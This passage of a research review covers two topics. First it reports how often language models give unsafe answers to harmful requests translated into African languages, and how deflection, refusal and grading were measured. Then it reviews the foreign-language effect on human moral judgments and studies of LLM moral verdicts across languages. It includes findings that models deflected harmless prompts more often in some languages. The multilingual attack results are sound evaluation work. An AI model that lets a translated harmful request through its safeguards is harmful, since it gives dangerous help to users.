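|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 61.6% | 29.2% | 9.2% |
| Hausa | 42.8% | 47.6% | 9.6% |
| Chichewa | 36.4% | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Yoruba | 26.8% | 34.4% | 38.8% |
| Igbo | 26.8% | 22.0% | 51.2% |
| Amharic | 15.2% | 21.6% | 63.2% |

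Amharic would be the safest language in the table if judged only by its share of unsafe answers, but the models also refused the fewest requests in it. The grader, GPT-4.1, agreed with the human labels on 79.8% of Swahili answers but only 57.0% of Amharic ones, so its reliability depended on the language, as in the joint test by government institutes.

Several results suggest that most of the extra deflection comes from poor understanding. Models also deflected harmless prompts more often in African languages; DeepSeek-3.2, for instance, deflected 11% of them in English and 47% in Amharic. Mixing English words into the harmful prompts reduced deflection. GPT-4o's deflection rate in Amharic fell from 43.7% to 26.8%, while its attack success rate rose only from 17.8% to 19.8%, so it refused most of the prompts it had stopped deflecting.

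A model that understands a prompt better does not always refuse it. On the Amharic prompts written for an African context, Grok-4.3 deflected much less often than Grok-3 (27.4% compared with 50.2%), but its attack success rate was higher (18.4% compared with 13.1%). If an attack success rate is low because the model misunderstands prompts, it may therefore rise as models improve.

Deflection does not always indicate misunderstanding, however. Gemini-3.1-Pro deflected 21.9% of harmful prompts in English, a language it understands very well, and some of those answers were probably harmless responses on a related subject. The increase in the deflection rate from English to another language is therefore a better sign of misunderstanding than the rate itself, though a model that understands the prompt could also redirect more often in some languages.

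### Why misunderstanding was rare in Grok

Koyejo and colleagues checked whether Grok only seemed safer outside English because it had misunderstood the prompts. They found misunderstanding in 2.2% of its answers in Javanese, Swahili and Bengali combined. The other two studies found high rates, but the models, languages and definitions all differ.

Capability is the most important difference. In the tool-use study, the small open models failed to recover the goal of more than half of the Swahili requests, while the commercial models failed on about 9%. Grok belongs in the more capable group. Language matters too. Even the commercial models failed on 26.5% of the Igbo requests, and the Grok check did not include Igbo. Capability also varies among commercial models, with Claude Haiku 4.5 recovering 57.4% of the Igbo goals and Gemini 2.5 Flash 85.5%.

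The Grok check also defined misunderstanding narrowly. An answer counted as a misunderstanding if, for example, the model said that it could not read the language or wrote something clearly unrelated because of a language barrier. Any answer that engaged with the content at all counted as genuine. If a model misread a key word but stayed near the topic, its answer would count as genuine under this check, while *TukaBench* could count it as a deflection.

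The two studies' results are close where they overlap most. In *TukaBench*, Grok-4.3 deflected 3% of the time on directly translated Swahili prompts and 4% of the time on the English originals. The Grok check found a misunderstanding rate of 1.8% for Swahili. The higher figures for Grok in *TukaBench* come mostly from other languages, prompts with African settings and the older Grok-3.

Undetected misunderstandings are unlikely to explain why Grok was less safe in English. After the researchers removed the misunderstandings they found, Grok's unsafe rate was 22.3% in English, 16.1% in Javanese, 15.0% in Swahili and 12.5% in Bengali. Removing more harmless answers would raise the other rates, but to reach the English level, misunderstandings would have to make up about 31% of all Javanese answers and 45% of all Bengali answers. The check found about 4% in Javanese and under 1% in Bengali,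 so a gap would remain even if it had missed most cases.

### What a multilingual score should separate

How a study counts unusable answers can change its result more than the language does. Suppose a model refuses 50 of 100 harmful requests, answers 10 unsafely and writes 40 garbled answers. If the garbled answers count as harmless, as they did in the tool-use study's main measure, the failure rate is 10%. If they count as missing data, as incoherent answers did in the Stanford study, the rate is 10 of 60, or about 17%. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety benchmark for African languages, instructs its grader to rate an answer low on safety if it is harmless only because it is incoherent or misses the point. Under that rule, the failure rate is 50%.

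The 10% figure estimates how often a user would get harmful help from this model today, while the 50% figure shows how often the model failed to handle a harmful request properly. Readers can calculate either figure if a report gives separate shares for refusals, other safe answers, deflections and unsafe answers. *AfriGuard* also scores language quality separately from safety, so a clumsy but clear refusal can still count as safe.

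A high refusal rate can also reflect unusable output rather than caution. *PowerBench* (2026), which tests requests that would shift power, found two models whose Swahili output was unusable. They refused 86% and 48% of requests in Swahili, compared with 8% and 18% in English. The benchmark excludes both models from its language comparison because their refusals would have made Swahili look unusually safe. Reporting a separate refusal rate for harmless requests would help expose such cases.

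Evaluators also need to separate errors in the test from errors in the model. Native speakers can check the translations before the test, starting with the prompts that produce the most unusual results. A short summary task can show whether the model understood each request. If a model has tools, evaluators need to measure separately how often it chooses to fetch harmful material, because it can fetch a page and then refuse to use it.

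Comparing refusals only on the requests that a model understood can be misleading, because understanding depends on the language. The remaining requests may be simpler in Igbo than in English, or concern different kinds of harm. Filtering can also greatly change what a test covers. *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* started with 300 harmful requests and kept 190 after checks on meaning and wording, including only 3 of the 20 about chemical or biological harm and none of the 45 about copyright. Using the same filtered set in every language makes the comparison fairer, but the result then applies only to the kinds of request that were kept.

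## How bilingual people judge moral dilemmas in a second language

The foreign-language effect is the tendency to decide differently in a second language. Keysar, Hayakawa and An first described it for choices about risk, where the wording of the options influenced people less in a foreign language. Research on moral choices has relied mainly on two sacrificial dilemmas, in which harming one person would save several.

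In the switch case, a runaway trolley is heading for five people, and pulling a switch would send it onto another track, where it would kill one person. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off a bridge into its path. Either action would kill one person and save five, but most people would pull the switch and not push the man. The footbridge case is personal because it requires direct physical force, and the switch case is impersonal.

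Psychologists call accepting the sacrifice a "utilitarian" answer, after the moral theory that judges acts by their outcomes, and refusing it a "deontological" answer, after the theory that judges acts by rules or duties. These labels describe only the answer, since a person can accept the sacrifice without caring much about saving the most lives.

### The first experiments

In *Your Morals Depend on Language* (2014), Costa, Foucart and colleagues gave the footbridge case to 317 people in four countries. Each person read it either in their native language or in a foreign language they had learned late, at about 14 on average. Of those reading in their native language, 20% said they would push the man, compared with 33% of those reading in a foreign language. The share rose in all four groups, from 0% to 7.5% among Koreans reading English and from 10% to 75% among people learning Hebrew in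 Israel. The Hebrew group had only 18 members, and without it the overall rise was from 21% to 31%.

In a second experiment, 725 students answered both cases. The table shows the share who accepted the sacrifice.

| Participants and case | Native language | Foreign language |
|---|---|---|
| Native Spanish speakers, footbridge (English as foreign language) | 19% | 47% |
| Native English speakers, footbridge (Spanish as foreign language) | 18% | 40% |
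| Everyone, footbridge | 18% | 44% |
| Everyone, switch | 81% | 80% |

Each group accepted the sacrifice more often in its foreign language. This is evidence against a cultural explanation. If Spanish had reminded readers of a culture that puts the group first, both groups should have accepted the sacrifice more often in Spanish.

Guessing can't explain the results either. If some readers had understood too little and answered at random, both figures would have moved towards 50%. About 81% of the readers would have had to guess to raise the footbridge figure from 18% to 44%, and that much guessing would have lowered the switch figure to about 56%, but it stayed at 80%.

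In their second experiment, Costa and colleagues assigned the language to whole classes of 10 to 50 students, so other differences between the classes could have contributed to the rise of 26 percentage points. In the first, they assigned it to each person separately, so its smaller rise of 13 points is a safer estimate.

### Replications and pooled estimates

So many people accepted the sacrifice in the switch case that using a second language could hardly have raised the number. *The Foreign Language Effect on Moral Judgment* (Geipel, Hadjichristidis and Surian, 2015) tested students who were less willing than those people to pull the switch.

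| Participants | Footbridge, native | Footbridge, foreign | Switch, native | Switch, foreign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 105 Italian students (English or German as foreign language) | 12.8% | 40% | 53.8% | 67.7% |
| 152 Chinese students (English as foreign language) | 9.7% | 22.2% | 56.5% | 56.7% |

The differences were statistically significant in the footbridge case but not in the switch case. However, the Italian students' increase in the switch case was slightly larger than the Chinese students' increase in the footbridge case, so these samples were too small to rule out a modest effect in the switch case.

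Geipel and colleagues also combined these two studies with a third. They expressed the effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups in standard deviations, where 0.2 counts as small and 0.5 as medium. The effect was 0.52 for the footbridge dilemma and 0.11 (95% confidence interval −0.07 to 0.29) for the switch dilemma.

Larger meta-analyses found a weaker effect. Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Moral foreign language effect and its moderating variables*, combined 97 results from 46 samples with 9,672 people. The overall effect was 0.23, measured in Hedges' *g*, which is nearly the same as *d*. It was 0.32 in personal dilemmas, but only 0.11 in impersonal dilemmas and 0.12 in stories about everyday morality, and neither of the smaller effects was significant. If 20% of people accept a sacrifice in their native language, an effect of 0.32 means that about 31% accept it in a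 foreign language. The effect in the second experiment by Costa and colleagues was about twice as large.

In impersonal dilemmas, Zhu and colleagues found a foreign-language effect of 0.27 in studies with rating scales, but only 0.05 in studies with yes-or-no answers. Using a foreign language may therefore make pulling the switch seem a little more acceptable without changing many decisions.

According to *Utilitarian moral agents are perceived as braver and more moral* (Białek, Milczarski and colleagues, 2025), Circi, Gatti and colleagues (2021) found almost the same overall effect, 0.22. Stankovic, Biedermann and Hamamura (2022), in *Not all bilinguals are the same*, also confirmed the effect for footbridge dilemmas. These meta-analyses draw on much of the same research, so their agreement is weaker support than three independent results would be.

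*The Impact of Foreign Language on Meta-Reasoning in Moral Decisions* (Hu, Martín-Luengo and Navarrete, 2026) found no effect of language on decisions. It is a registered report, for which researchers fix their methods and predictions in advance. In the first study, 150 native English speakers who also spoke Spanish judged 12 personal and 12 impersonal dilemmas in one of the two languages. The odds of accepting a sacrifice in Spanish were 0.98 times the odds in English (confidence interval 0.70 to 1.38). The researchers had planned the sample to detect a ratio of 1.64. The effect of language did not differ significantly between personal and impersonal dilemmas.

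Hu and colleagues list six earlier papers that found no effect and four that found a reversed one, and suspect that journals have favored positive results. If so, the pooled estimates are too high. But their own participants, unusually for this research, had started learning Spanish at about seven on average and rated their proficiency at 5.5 out of 7. Their result is therefore weak evidence about people who learned a language late and speak it less well.

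### What a "utilitarian" answer can mean

In the footbridge case, the choice that saves the most lives also breaks the rule against killing. Someone may accept it because they care more about the outcome or because they care less about the harm, and counting utilitarian answers doesn't show which. *Beyond Trolleyology* (Gawronski and Ng, 2024) gives the example of people with strong psychopathic traits, who accept such sacrifices more often than others do. This is probably because causing harm bothers them less, not because they care more about other people's welfare.

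A technique called process dissociation separates the two by adding dilemmas in which the harm would achieve little, such as killing one person to spare five others minor injuries. These dilemmas are congruent, because concern for outcomes and aversion to harm both favor answering "no". In the usual, incongruent dilemmas, they favor opposite answers. Researchers then calculate two scores from the shares of "no" answers:

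U = P(no | congruent) − P(no | incongruent)

D = P(no | incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

U measures how much the size of the benefit affects a person's answers. D measures how often the person rejects harm when concern for outcomes does not decide the answer. In the made-up example below, the share of people who accept a useful sacrifice rises from 40% to 55% in both foreign-language groups, but for a different reason in each group.

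| Group | "No" in congruent dilemmas | "No" in incongruent dilemmas | U | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Native language | 80% | 60% | 0.20 | 0.75 |
| Foreign language, more concern for outcomes | 85% | 45% | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| Foreign language, less aversion to harm | 65% | 45% | 0.20 | 0.56 |

Congruent dilemmas, in which the harm is pointless, distinguish people who care more about outcomes from people who mind harm less, because the former reject the harm more often and the latter accept it more often.

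Hayakawa, Tannenbaum and colleagues used this technique in six experiments with speakers of English, German and Spanish, reported in *Thinking More or Feeling Less* (2017). D was lower in the foreign language, but U was not higher. Muda, Niszczota and colleagues found that both scores fell, in *Reading dilemmas in a foreign language reduces both deontological and utilitarian response tendencies*. In the second study by Hu and colleagues, with 121 participants, language changed neither score significantly, although people with weaker Spanish had lower D scores. The studies differ on which scores fell, but none shows greater concern for outcomes. Hu and colleagues mention other research that suggests an increase.

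In process dissociation, answering "no" always means doing nothing, so a person who dislikes intervening in general looks like someone with a strong aversion to harm. The CNI model, which Gawronski and Ng review, adds dilemmas in which a moral norm requires action. It uses four versions of each dilemma to estimate sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and a general preference for inaction (I).

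In one set, a hospital director is dealing with a virus and an infected student. In two versions, the director can stop the virus with a drug that would kill the student, so a norm forbids acting. In the other two, a norm requires acting because the student will die unless the director lets her leave quarantine for treatment at home, which could spread the virus. In each pair, the virus is deadly to children and old people in one version and causes only stomach cramps in the other, which changes whether acting does more good than harm.

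The model treats an answer as a series of steps. With probability C, a person chooses the better outcome. If consequences do not decide the answer, the person follows the norm with probability N. If neither decides it, the person does nothing with probability I. When a norm forbids an action that would do more good than harm, as in the footbridge case, the probability of acting is therefore

P(act) = C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I).

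If C is 0.20, N is 0.30 and I is 0.60, the probability of acting is about 42%. It rises to 48% or 49% if C increases to 0.28, if N falls to 0.10 or if I falls to 0.50. With only the footbridge case, researchers could not tell which parameter had changed. The other three versions let them identify it, because each parameter affects the four answers in a different pattern.

Białek and colleagues conclude from earlier research, including an experiment with the CNI model, that a foreign language weakens both concern for outcomes and concern for rules. They use an example to show how this could still lead to more sacrifices. Suppose in a personal dilemma the inclination to follow the rule has a strength of 10 and the inclination to save the most people has a strength of 8. If a foreign language weakens both by a quarter, they fall to 7.5 and 6. The gap shrinks from 2 points to 1.5, so more people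 accept the sacrifice. If both start at 8 in an impersonal dilemma, both fall to 6 and the balance stays the same.

This would explain why the effect is larger in the footbridge case, but the assumption of equal strengths does not fit every sample. About 80% of the students tested by Costa and colleagues would pull the switch, so the inclination to save the most people was probably stronger than the rule. The difference in strength should then have shrunk in a foreign language, and fewer students should have chosen to pull the switch, but the share who did hardly changed.

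### Emotion, deliberation and norms

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for the effect: a foreign language weakens emotional reactions, makes people deliberate more, or makes social and moral norms come to mind less easily.

Costa and colleagues favored the explanation that a foreign language blunts emotion. Earlier research had found that emotional phrases in a foreign language feel weaker and produce smaller changes in skin conductance, a measure of arousal. If horror stops people from pushing the man, a weaker reaction should make them more willing to push him. The switch case provokes less horror, so language should affect that decision less.

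Geipel and colleagues tested this explanation by asking their Chinese participants how upset, worried and sad each case made them. Average distress was 5.38 out of 7 in Chinese and 4.88 in English. It fell by about the same amount in both cases, but people's answers changed only in the footbridge case. That alone does not refute the explanation, since emotion might affect decisions only when the harm is personal. A mediation analysis, which tests whether the difference in distress accounts for the difference in judgment, provides stronger evidence against it. People who read the footbridge case in English rated pushing the man 1.4 points more permissible on a seven-point scale, and distress explained almost none of that difference.

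However, the distress scale may have measured general sadness about a story in which someone dies, rather than revulsion at pushing a man to his death. Participants rated their feelings after deciding, and they reported more distress about the switch case (5.30) than the footbridge case (4.96).

Physical measurements have not settled the matter. In *Language Nativeness Modulates Physiological Responses to Moral vs. Immoral Concepts*, Gao, Wu and colleagues (2023) recorded the brain activity of 31 Chinese–English bilinguals while they sorted words such as "kindness" and "murder" into moral and immoral. English words produced a weaker early response than Chinese words, which the researchers linked to automatic and emotional processing, and a stronger late response, which they linked to more elaborate thought. But skin conductance and pulse did not differ between the languages. Participants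 were also slower and less accurate in English, so the late response may partly reflect the effort of reading it. The study also did not test moral dilemmas, such as whether to sacrifice one person to save five.

Research on regional languages also challenges this explanation. Hu and colleagues describe work by Miozzo and colleagues on people who had learned both Italian and a regional language such as Venetian early in life. These participants had equally strong emotional responses in both languages, but they gave more utilitarian answers in the regional one.

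The deliberation explanation is that a foreign language is harder to process, so people slow down and weigh costs and benefits more carefully. But Costa and colleagues noted that mental load and stress usually make people less utilitarian, which is a reason to expect the opposite. Their evidence was mixed. On a three-problem test in which the intuitive answer is wrong, 60% of the students who used a foreign language solved at least one problem, compared with 47% of those who used their native language. But among students who solved none, the foreign language still raised acceptance of the footbridge sacrifice by 27 points, about as much as in the whole sample. Hu and colleagues report that later research found no difference between languages on the test.

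Hu and colleagues examined deliberation more directly by asking people for an immediate answer and then letting them reconsider. In their first study, people who used Spanish were less confident in their first answer, spent longer reconsidering it (16.6 seconds on average, compared with 9.0 in English), and changed their minds more often, but they did not accept more sacrifices. They probably spent some of the extra time rereading the Spanish text, and the second study found no difference in how often people changed their minds. Still, the results suggest that people can hesitate more in a foreign language without becoming more utilitarian. This and the lack of an increase in U make deliberation the weakest of the three explanations.

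Geipel and colleagues proposed instead that a foreign language might bring fewer norms to mind. People learn many rules as children, often when a parent tells them not to do something, and memories are easier to retrieve in the language in which they were formed. Familiar rules forbid pushing people but not pulling switches, which would explain why the effect appears mainly in the footbridge case.

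The norm explanation also predicts an effect in impersonal cases that break a familiar rule. To test this, Geipel and colleagues asked 72 German speakers about keeping the cash from a rich person's lost wallet. They found a significant effect there, but not in a case where a parent must smother a crying baby to hide a group from soldiers. They suggest the baby case differs because the baby would die anyway.

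But the ratings hardly support a distinction between these two cases. On the seven-point scale, a foreign language raised the average rating by 0.52 points for the wallet, 0.51 for the footbridge, 0.45 for the baby and 0.20 for the switch. A test found no evidence that the effect differed between the four dilemmas. The sample was too small to show which kinds of dilemma language affects.

Zhu and colleagues found a small, non-significant effect for everyday moral stories. This also counts against the norm explanation, because such stories often involve familiar rules. The findings on Venetian are hard to reconcile with the version based on childhood memories, since speakers learned both languages early. Process dissociation cannot distinguish between the norm and emotion explanations, because D should fall whether people feel less horror at a killing or think less readily of the rule against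 it.

Another possible explanation is that people who read a story in a foreign language imagine the victims as foreigners and care less about them. Geipel and colleagues cite an earlier study in which researchers told participants that the characters came from their own country. The language effect still appeared, so imagined nationality cannot be the whole cause.

### What the effect depends on

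Results are most consistent for the footbridge case and sometimes differ for other personal dilemmas. *Bilinguals on the footbridge* (Teitelbaum Dorfman, Kogan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 57 experiments from 11 articles. One experiment found no effect of language across 22 personal dilemmas, but did find one when the researchers analysed the footbridge case separately. In another, the effect seemed smaller when people could drop the man by pressing a button instead of pushing him. Corey, Hayakawa and colleagues found that the effect also varies with the severity of the harm needed to save the larger group.

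Proficiency probably matters too, though the evidence is inconsistent. In the second experiment by Costa and colleagues, a foreign language raised acceptance in the footbridge case by 32 points among less proficient students and by 20 points among more proficient ones. Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues divided their experiments at a self-rated proficiency of 70%. Below this level, nearly 85% of the experiments with personal dilemmas found a significant effect, and above it the results followed no clear pattern. But counting significant results ignores effect sizes and sample sizes, and none of the experiments tested people with low proficiency.

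The meta-analyses disagree as well. Stankovic and colleagues found that more proficient speakers were less likely to accept a sacrifice, while Circi and colleagues found no influence of proficiency. The disagreement may be partly due to how researchers measure proficiency. In the review by Teitelbaum Dorfman and colleagues, 86% of the studies relied entirely on people's ratings of their own ability. Two people who both rate themselves "good" may differ a great deal in how well they read a dilemma.

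Circi and colleagues found that the similarity of the two languages matters. This fits the lack of an effect in experiments with Swedish and Norwegian, which are closely related. But Zhu and colleagues found no influence of language family. Family is a crude measure of similarity, since English and Swedish are both Germanic but differ much more than Swedish and Norwegian do.

People who learned both languages in early childhood often show no overall effect of language on their moral judgments. In *Meanness trumps language*, Flexas, López-Penadés and colleagues (2023) tested 52 students in Mallorca who had grown up with Catalan and learned Spanish at an average age of about two and a half. Each student judged 16 dilemmas, half in each language. Language did not affect their decisions, decision times or emotional ratings. Students who scored higher on meanness, a trait that includes cruelty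 and lack of empathy, accepted more sacrifices in both languages.

Several factors could explain the result. The students had learned both languages early, spoke both well and used both at school and in public life, and the languages are similar. The instructions were also in Catalan throughout, whereas Costa and colleagues ran their first experiment entirely in the assigned language. The study cannot show which of these conditions removes the effect, or rule out an effect too small for its sample to detect.

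Wong and Ng (2018), in *Moral Judgement in Early Bilinguals*, tested 86 students in Singapore who had begun to learn English and Mandarin before the age of three. Each student rated personal and impersonal versions of five dilemmas in one of the languages. Average willingness to accept a sacrifice did not differ between English and Mandarin. But the more dominant the test language was for a student, the more the student distinguished between the two versions, accepting impersonal sacrifices more readily than personal ones. The measure of dominance combined language history, use, proficiency and attitudes, so the result does not show which of these matters. It suggests that a language learned in infancy can later become the weaker one for moral judgment.

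The effect may also occur in languages that people learn outside school. Białek and colleagues interviewed 103 Tanzanians whose native language was Chagga and who had learned Swahili informally. Participants heard about a man who sacrificed one villager to save five people from a wildebeest stampede, and rated how moral and how brave he was. On ten-point scales, his ratings were about 1.2 points higher for morality and 1.0 point higher for bravery in Swahili than in Chagga. The difference was similar whether he guided the animals towards the villager or asked the unsuspecting villager to make a noise that would attract them. The researchers did not measure proficiency or have the translations checked independently. They also asked only about a man who chose to sacrifice the villager, so the higher ratings could reflect greater leniency in Swahili towards any questionable act.

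## How models judge moral dilemmas in different languages

To show a foreign-language effect, a model would have to accept more sacrifices in its weaker languages. The increase would have to be larger in personal dilemmas, such as the footbridge case, than in impersonal ones, such as the switch case. It would also have to shrink as the model became more proficient in those languages.

Tests of models, like tests of people, need both footbridge and switch dilemmas to rule out guessing. A model that often answered at random in Swahili might accept more footbridge sacrifices than it does in English, but it would probably also accept fewer switch sacrifices.

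A model also has no native language. In *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?*, Khandelwal, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) suggest treating English as a model's first language and languages such as Hindi and Swahili as its third or fourth. They speculate that a model may translate a Swahili dilemma into English internally, reason about it and translate the answer back. If so, its Swahili verdicts should match its English ones apart from translation errors, and there would be no foreign-language effect. For models from Chinese developers, Chinese may be as strong as English. Researchers therefore need to measure proficiency separately, for example by a model's accuracy on ordinary questions in each language.

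### The first tests

Agarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2024) examined whether models show a foreign-language effect in *Ethical Reasoning and Moral Value Alignment of LLMs Depend on the Language*. They gave GPT-4, ChatGPT and Llama 2 four dilemmas, each with an instruction to rank one value above another, such as loyalty to a friend above professional impartiality. In English, GPT-4 gave the verdict implied by the instruction 93.3% of the time, compared with 62.7% in Hindi. Khandelwal and colleagues gave the same models nine dilemmas and asked which considerations mattered most. Verdicts varied by language, and scores for principled reasoning were lowest in Hindi and Swahili. Poor comprehension could explain both results, and neither study measured how willing models were to sacrifice someone. *Language Model Alignment in Multilingual Trolley Problems* (Jin, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2024)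 came closer to measuring this by testing 19 models in 107 languages on whom a self-driving car with failed brakes should spare. The cases came from an online experiment called the Moral Machine.

### Separating the input language from the reasoning language

These tests changed the language of the whole prompt, so any step from reading to answering could have changed the verdict. Li and colleagues varied the input language and the reasoning language separately, using English and Chinese. They used the 847 Reddit dilemmas and adapted 1,048 more from a Chinese benchmark, and used language models to translate each set into the other language. In every dilemma, a narrator describes a conflict and the model decides whether the narrator was at fault.

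Nine reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4, DeepSeek-R1 and Grok 4, judged the stories in all four combinations of languages. Four other models judged them only with everything in English or everything in Chinese. Two of those four did not reason in Chinese even when told to, and the other two do not write a separate reasoning trace.

The made-up figures below show how the calculation works. They are the shares of narrators that a model judges at fault.

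| Input language | English reasoning | Chinese reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| English | 40% | 33% |
| Chinese | 37% | 29% |

If Y(input, reasoning) is the share judged at fault, then

input effect = (|Y(CN, EN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(EN, CN)|) ÷ 2 = (3 + 4) ÷ 2 = 3.5 points

reasoning effect = (|Y(EN, CN) − Y(EN, EN)| + |Y(CN, CN) − Y(CN, EN)|) ÷ 2 = (7 + 8) ÷ 2 = 7.5 points.

An ordinary test would compare only the all-English and all-Chinese figures, so it would show the 11-point difference but not how much of it comes from each step.

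Li and colleagues report that on the Reddit dilemmas, the input language had an average effect of 3.5 points and the reasoning language had an average effect of 7.2. On the Chinese dilemmas, the effects were 3.3 and 6.9 points. However, the Reddit averages do not match the rates they list for individual models. The same calculation on those rates gives about 7.2 points for the input language and 11.3 for the reasoning language. The reasoning language has the larger effect either way, but its effect may not be twice as large.

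The reasoning language also affected some models much more than others. Its effect was over 20 points for Ernie, a Chinese model, and under 3 points for Claude. On average, reasoning in Chinese made verdicts more lenient in both sets of dilemmas. Changing the input language made some models harsher and others more lenient.

The reasoning language affected overall rates more than the input language did, but it did not reverse more verdicts. On the Reddit dilemmas, changing the input language reversed an average of 18.3% of verdicts, compared with 17.8% for the reasoning language. On the Chinese dilemmas, the figures were 16.1% and 13.1%. Reversals caused by the input language mostly cancelled out in the overall rate. But when Li and colleagues switched the reasoning language from English to Chinese, 68% of the reversals went from "at fault" to "not at fault", so the rate fell. The input language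 therefore matters about as much as the reasoning language to someone asking about a single dilemma.

Some reversals may come from the rewording involved in translation rather than from the switch to Chinese. Rewording can change a verdict even within one language. Jin and colleagues gave two Llama models five paraphrases of each self-driving-car case, and in about 24% of cases, fewer than four of the five answers agreed. Li and colleagues did not compare paraphrases within a language, so it is unclear how many of their reversals come from the change of language.

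To find out what changed in the models' judgments, the researchers had five models rate how strongly each story involved concerns such as harm, equality and loyalty, then estimated how much each concern affected the verdicts. The concerns' order of importance stayed similar across language conditions, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. The main change was in overall severity, which suggests that models mostly kept similar priorities but judged more leniently in Chinese.

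In individual cases, the difference between languages can still look like a change of values. One narrator had taken in her sister's family after they lost their apartment, and asked the sister and her husband to stop showering together. The verdict in English was that she was wrong to restrict guests under extreme stress, while the verdict in Chinese was that she was not at fault because homeowners may set basic rules. Li and colleagues chose such examples for their large shifts, so they do not show how common such shifts are.

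### What else the instruction changed

To make a model reason in Chinese, Li and colleagues told it that it was a native Chinese speaker who thought only in Chinese, and instructed it to write all its output in Chinese. This changed the persona and the response language along with the reasoning language. A model might judge more leniently because it is imitating a Chinese person, whatever language it reasons in.

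A small experiment with 30 stories and three models tested the role of the persona. The models received a new instruction to answer in Chinese but keep the ethical standards they would apply in English. The share of verdicts that differed from the English ones fell from 50.0% to 36.7% for Ernie, from 28.6% to 25.0% for Qwen and from 11.5% to 7.7% for Claude. With so few stories, the change for Qwen and Claude amounts to about one verdict each. Asking for English standards did not reliably remove the differences, but the experiment can't show how much of the original effect came from the persona. It also did not separate the effect of the reasoning language from that of the response language.

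When told to reason in Chinese about English stories, the models nearly always did, but some kept reasoning in Chinese when told to reason in English about Chinese stories. In the six models that switched to English more than 90% of the time, the reasoning effect was 5.2 points and the input effect was 3.5 points. In the other three, the effects were 10.7 and 3.1 points. If the language of the trace were the only cause, the reasoning effect would probably be weaker in models that often failed to switch. The persona or the response language may therefore have contributed.

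The translations are a less likely explanation. Li and colleagues repeated the Reddit test on eight of the models, using Google Translate, and found an input effect of 3.4 points and a reasoning effect of 7.8 points. The average shift towards leniency between the all-English and all-Chinese conditions shrank from 5.6 points to 2.6, but the difference between the two translation methods was not statistically significant.

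Chinese traces also had only about a quarter as many characters as English ones. Chinese needs fewer characters to express the same content, so this does not mean that the models reasoned only a quarter as much. But lenient verdicts tended to come with shorter traces, and the researchers did not compare traces of equal length. Less deliberation could therefore explain part of the leniency.

Models sometimes reached different verdicts in English and Chinese even when their reasoning was similar. Li and colleagues measured how close in meaning the English and Chinese traces about each story were. In the most similar quarter of pairs, the verdicts differed 14.5% of the time, compared with 19.3% overall. The rate fell to 2.9% when the explanations given with the verdicts were also very similar. That figure is less informative, because a model explains its verdict after giving it, and opposite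 verdicts will rarely have similar explanations.

The study covers only English and Chinese, so it cannot show whether Chinese in particular makes models more lenient or whether any language other than English would. Tests in more languages would also show whether verdicts change more in languages with little training text.

### Agreement with people in six languages

In *One Model, Many Morals*, Farid, Lin and colleagues (2025) tested 13 open models in Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish. They wrote the prompts in the language of the dilemma, intending the input, reasoning and response languages to change together. They used weighted F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, to measure how well the models' verdicts matched human judgments.

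UniMoral, one of the four benchmarks, contains dilemmas and judgments that people supplied separately in each language, so translation errors cannot explain the differences in the average scores.

| English | Spanish | Chinese | Russian | Arabic | Hindi |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 0.47 | 0.32 |

The models matched English speakers' judgments much better than Hindi speakers'. But each language had only 194 dilemmas, and the dilemmas in some languages may have been harder or divided people more. The Hindi score is also suspiciously low. On two-option questions with evenly split answers, a model that always picked the same option would score 0.33, so a low score could come from repetitive or unusable answers instead of a different moral view. Farid and colleagues give an example from another benchmark in which the model's Hindi answer contained no usable verdict.

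English also led on the two benchmarks of English origin, as one would expect. On the benchmark of Chinese origin, Chinese scored slightly below English, and Russian scored highest, at 0.51. Random answers to evenly split yes-or-no questions would score about 0.50, so the models had little success in any language and the ranking of the languages means little. The native dilemmas are much better evidence of an English advantage.

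Farid and colleagues found little evidence that models adopt the moral values of a language's speakers when they switch to that language. They tested whether the human judges' answers to moral-values questionnaires predicted the models' choices on the native dilemmas. In Arabic, Chinese and Hindi, none of the five values they measured was a significant predictor. In the other three languages, a few values were, but in no consistent pattern. With these samples, the study could have missed weak relationships.

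The models' explanations varied less than their verdicts. Farid and colleagues used Llama-3.3-70B to classify the moral theories in Qwen3.5-27B's explanations. Utilitarian reasoning was the most common type in every language except Hindi, where reasoning from duties was more common. Some prompts told the model to apply a particular moral theory, so the explanations partly reflect those instructions.

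### Tracing answers to training text

Farid and colleagues could also search the published training data of one model, OLMo-2-32B. They used OLMoTrace, which finds exact word sequences shared by an answer and the training text. In 26,382 English answers, about 3.1% of the tokens were part of such a match. On the native dilemmas, the share ranged from about 1.8% in Hindi to 3.9% in Russian. Correct and incorrect answers overlapped with the training text equally often.

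The researchers conclude that the model generalizes from many sources and rarely reproduces moral judgments word for word. The low overlap supports this, but the settings may have lowered the figure by capping the density of matches at 0.05. Only about 1% of the matching tokens were in the verdict, as expected given that the verdict is a single digit and the reasoning around it is many words long.

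The matching text was usually in the same language as the answer. Among matches with a web address, this was true of about 97% for English answers, 89% for Chinese and 85% for Spanish. A search for exact wording will nearly always find text in the language of the answer, so these figures do not show that the model learned its moral reasoning separately in each language. If the model had learned a principle from English text and then expressed it in Hindi, the tool would not find the English source, so the method cannot show whether moral judgments carry over from English. Farid and colleagues also caution that a match does not show that a document caused a judgment.

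### Comparison with the human pattern

Like bilingual people, models can change their moral verdicts with the language. Li and colleagues also point to a similarity in direction, since people tend to be more permissive in a foreign language and the models were more lenient in Chinese. The closest human result is the Tanzanian one, in which people judged a sacrifice more leniently in Swahili than in Chagga. But Li and colleagues used everyday conflicts, and clearing the narrator of a family quarrel differs from accepting a death to save five people.

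A foreign-language effect should depend on which language is weaker, as it did for the Spanish and English speakers whom Costa and colleagues tested. Li and colleagues did not measure which language was stronger in each model, but Ernie became much more lenient when it reasoned in Chinese. If Chinese is Ernie's stronger language, this is the opposite of the human pattern. The results would fit better if both Western and Chinese models generally tend to be lenient in Chinese.

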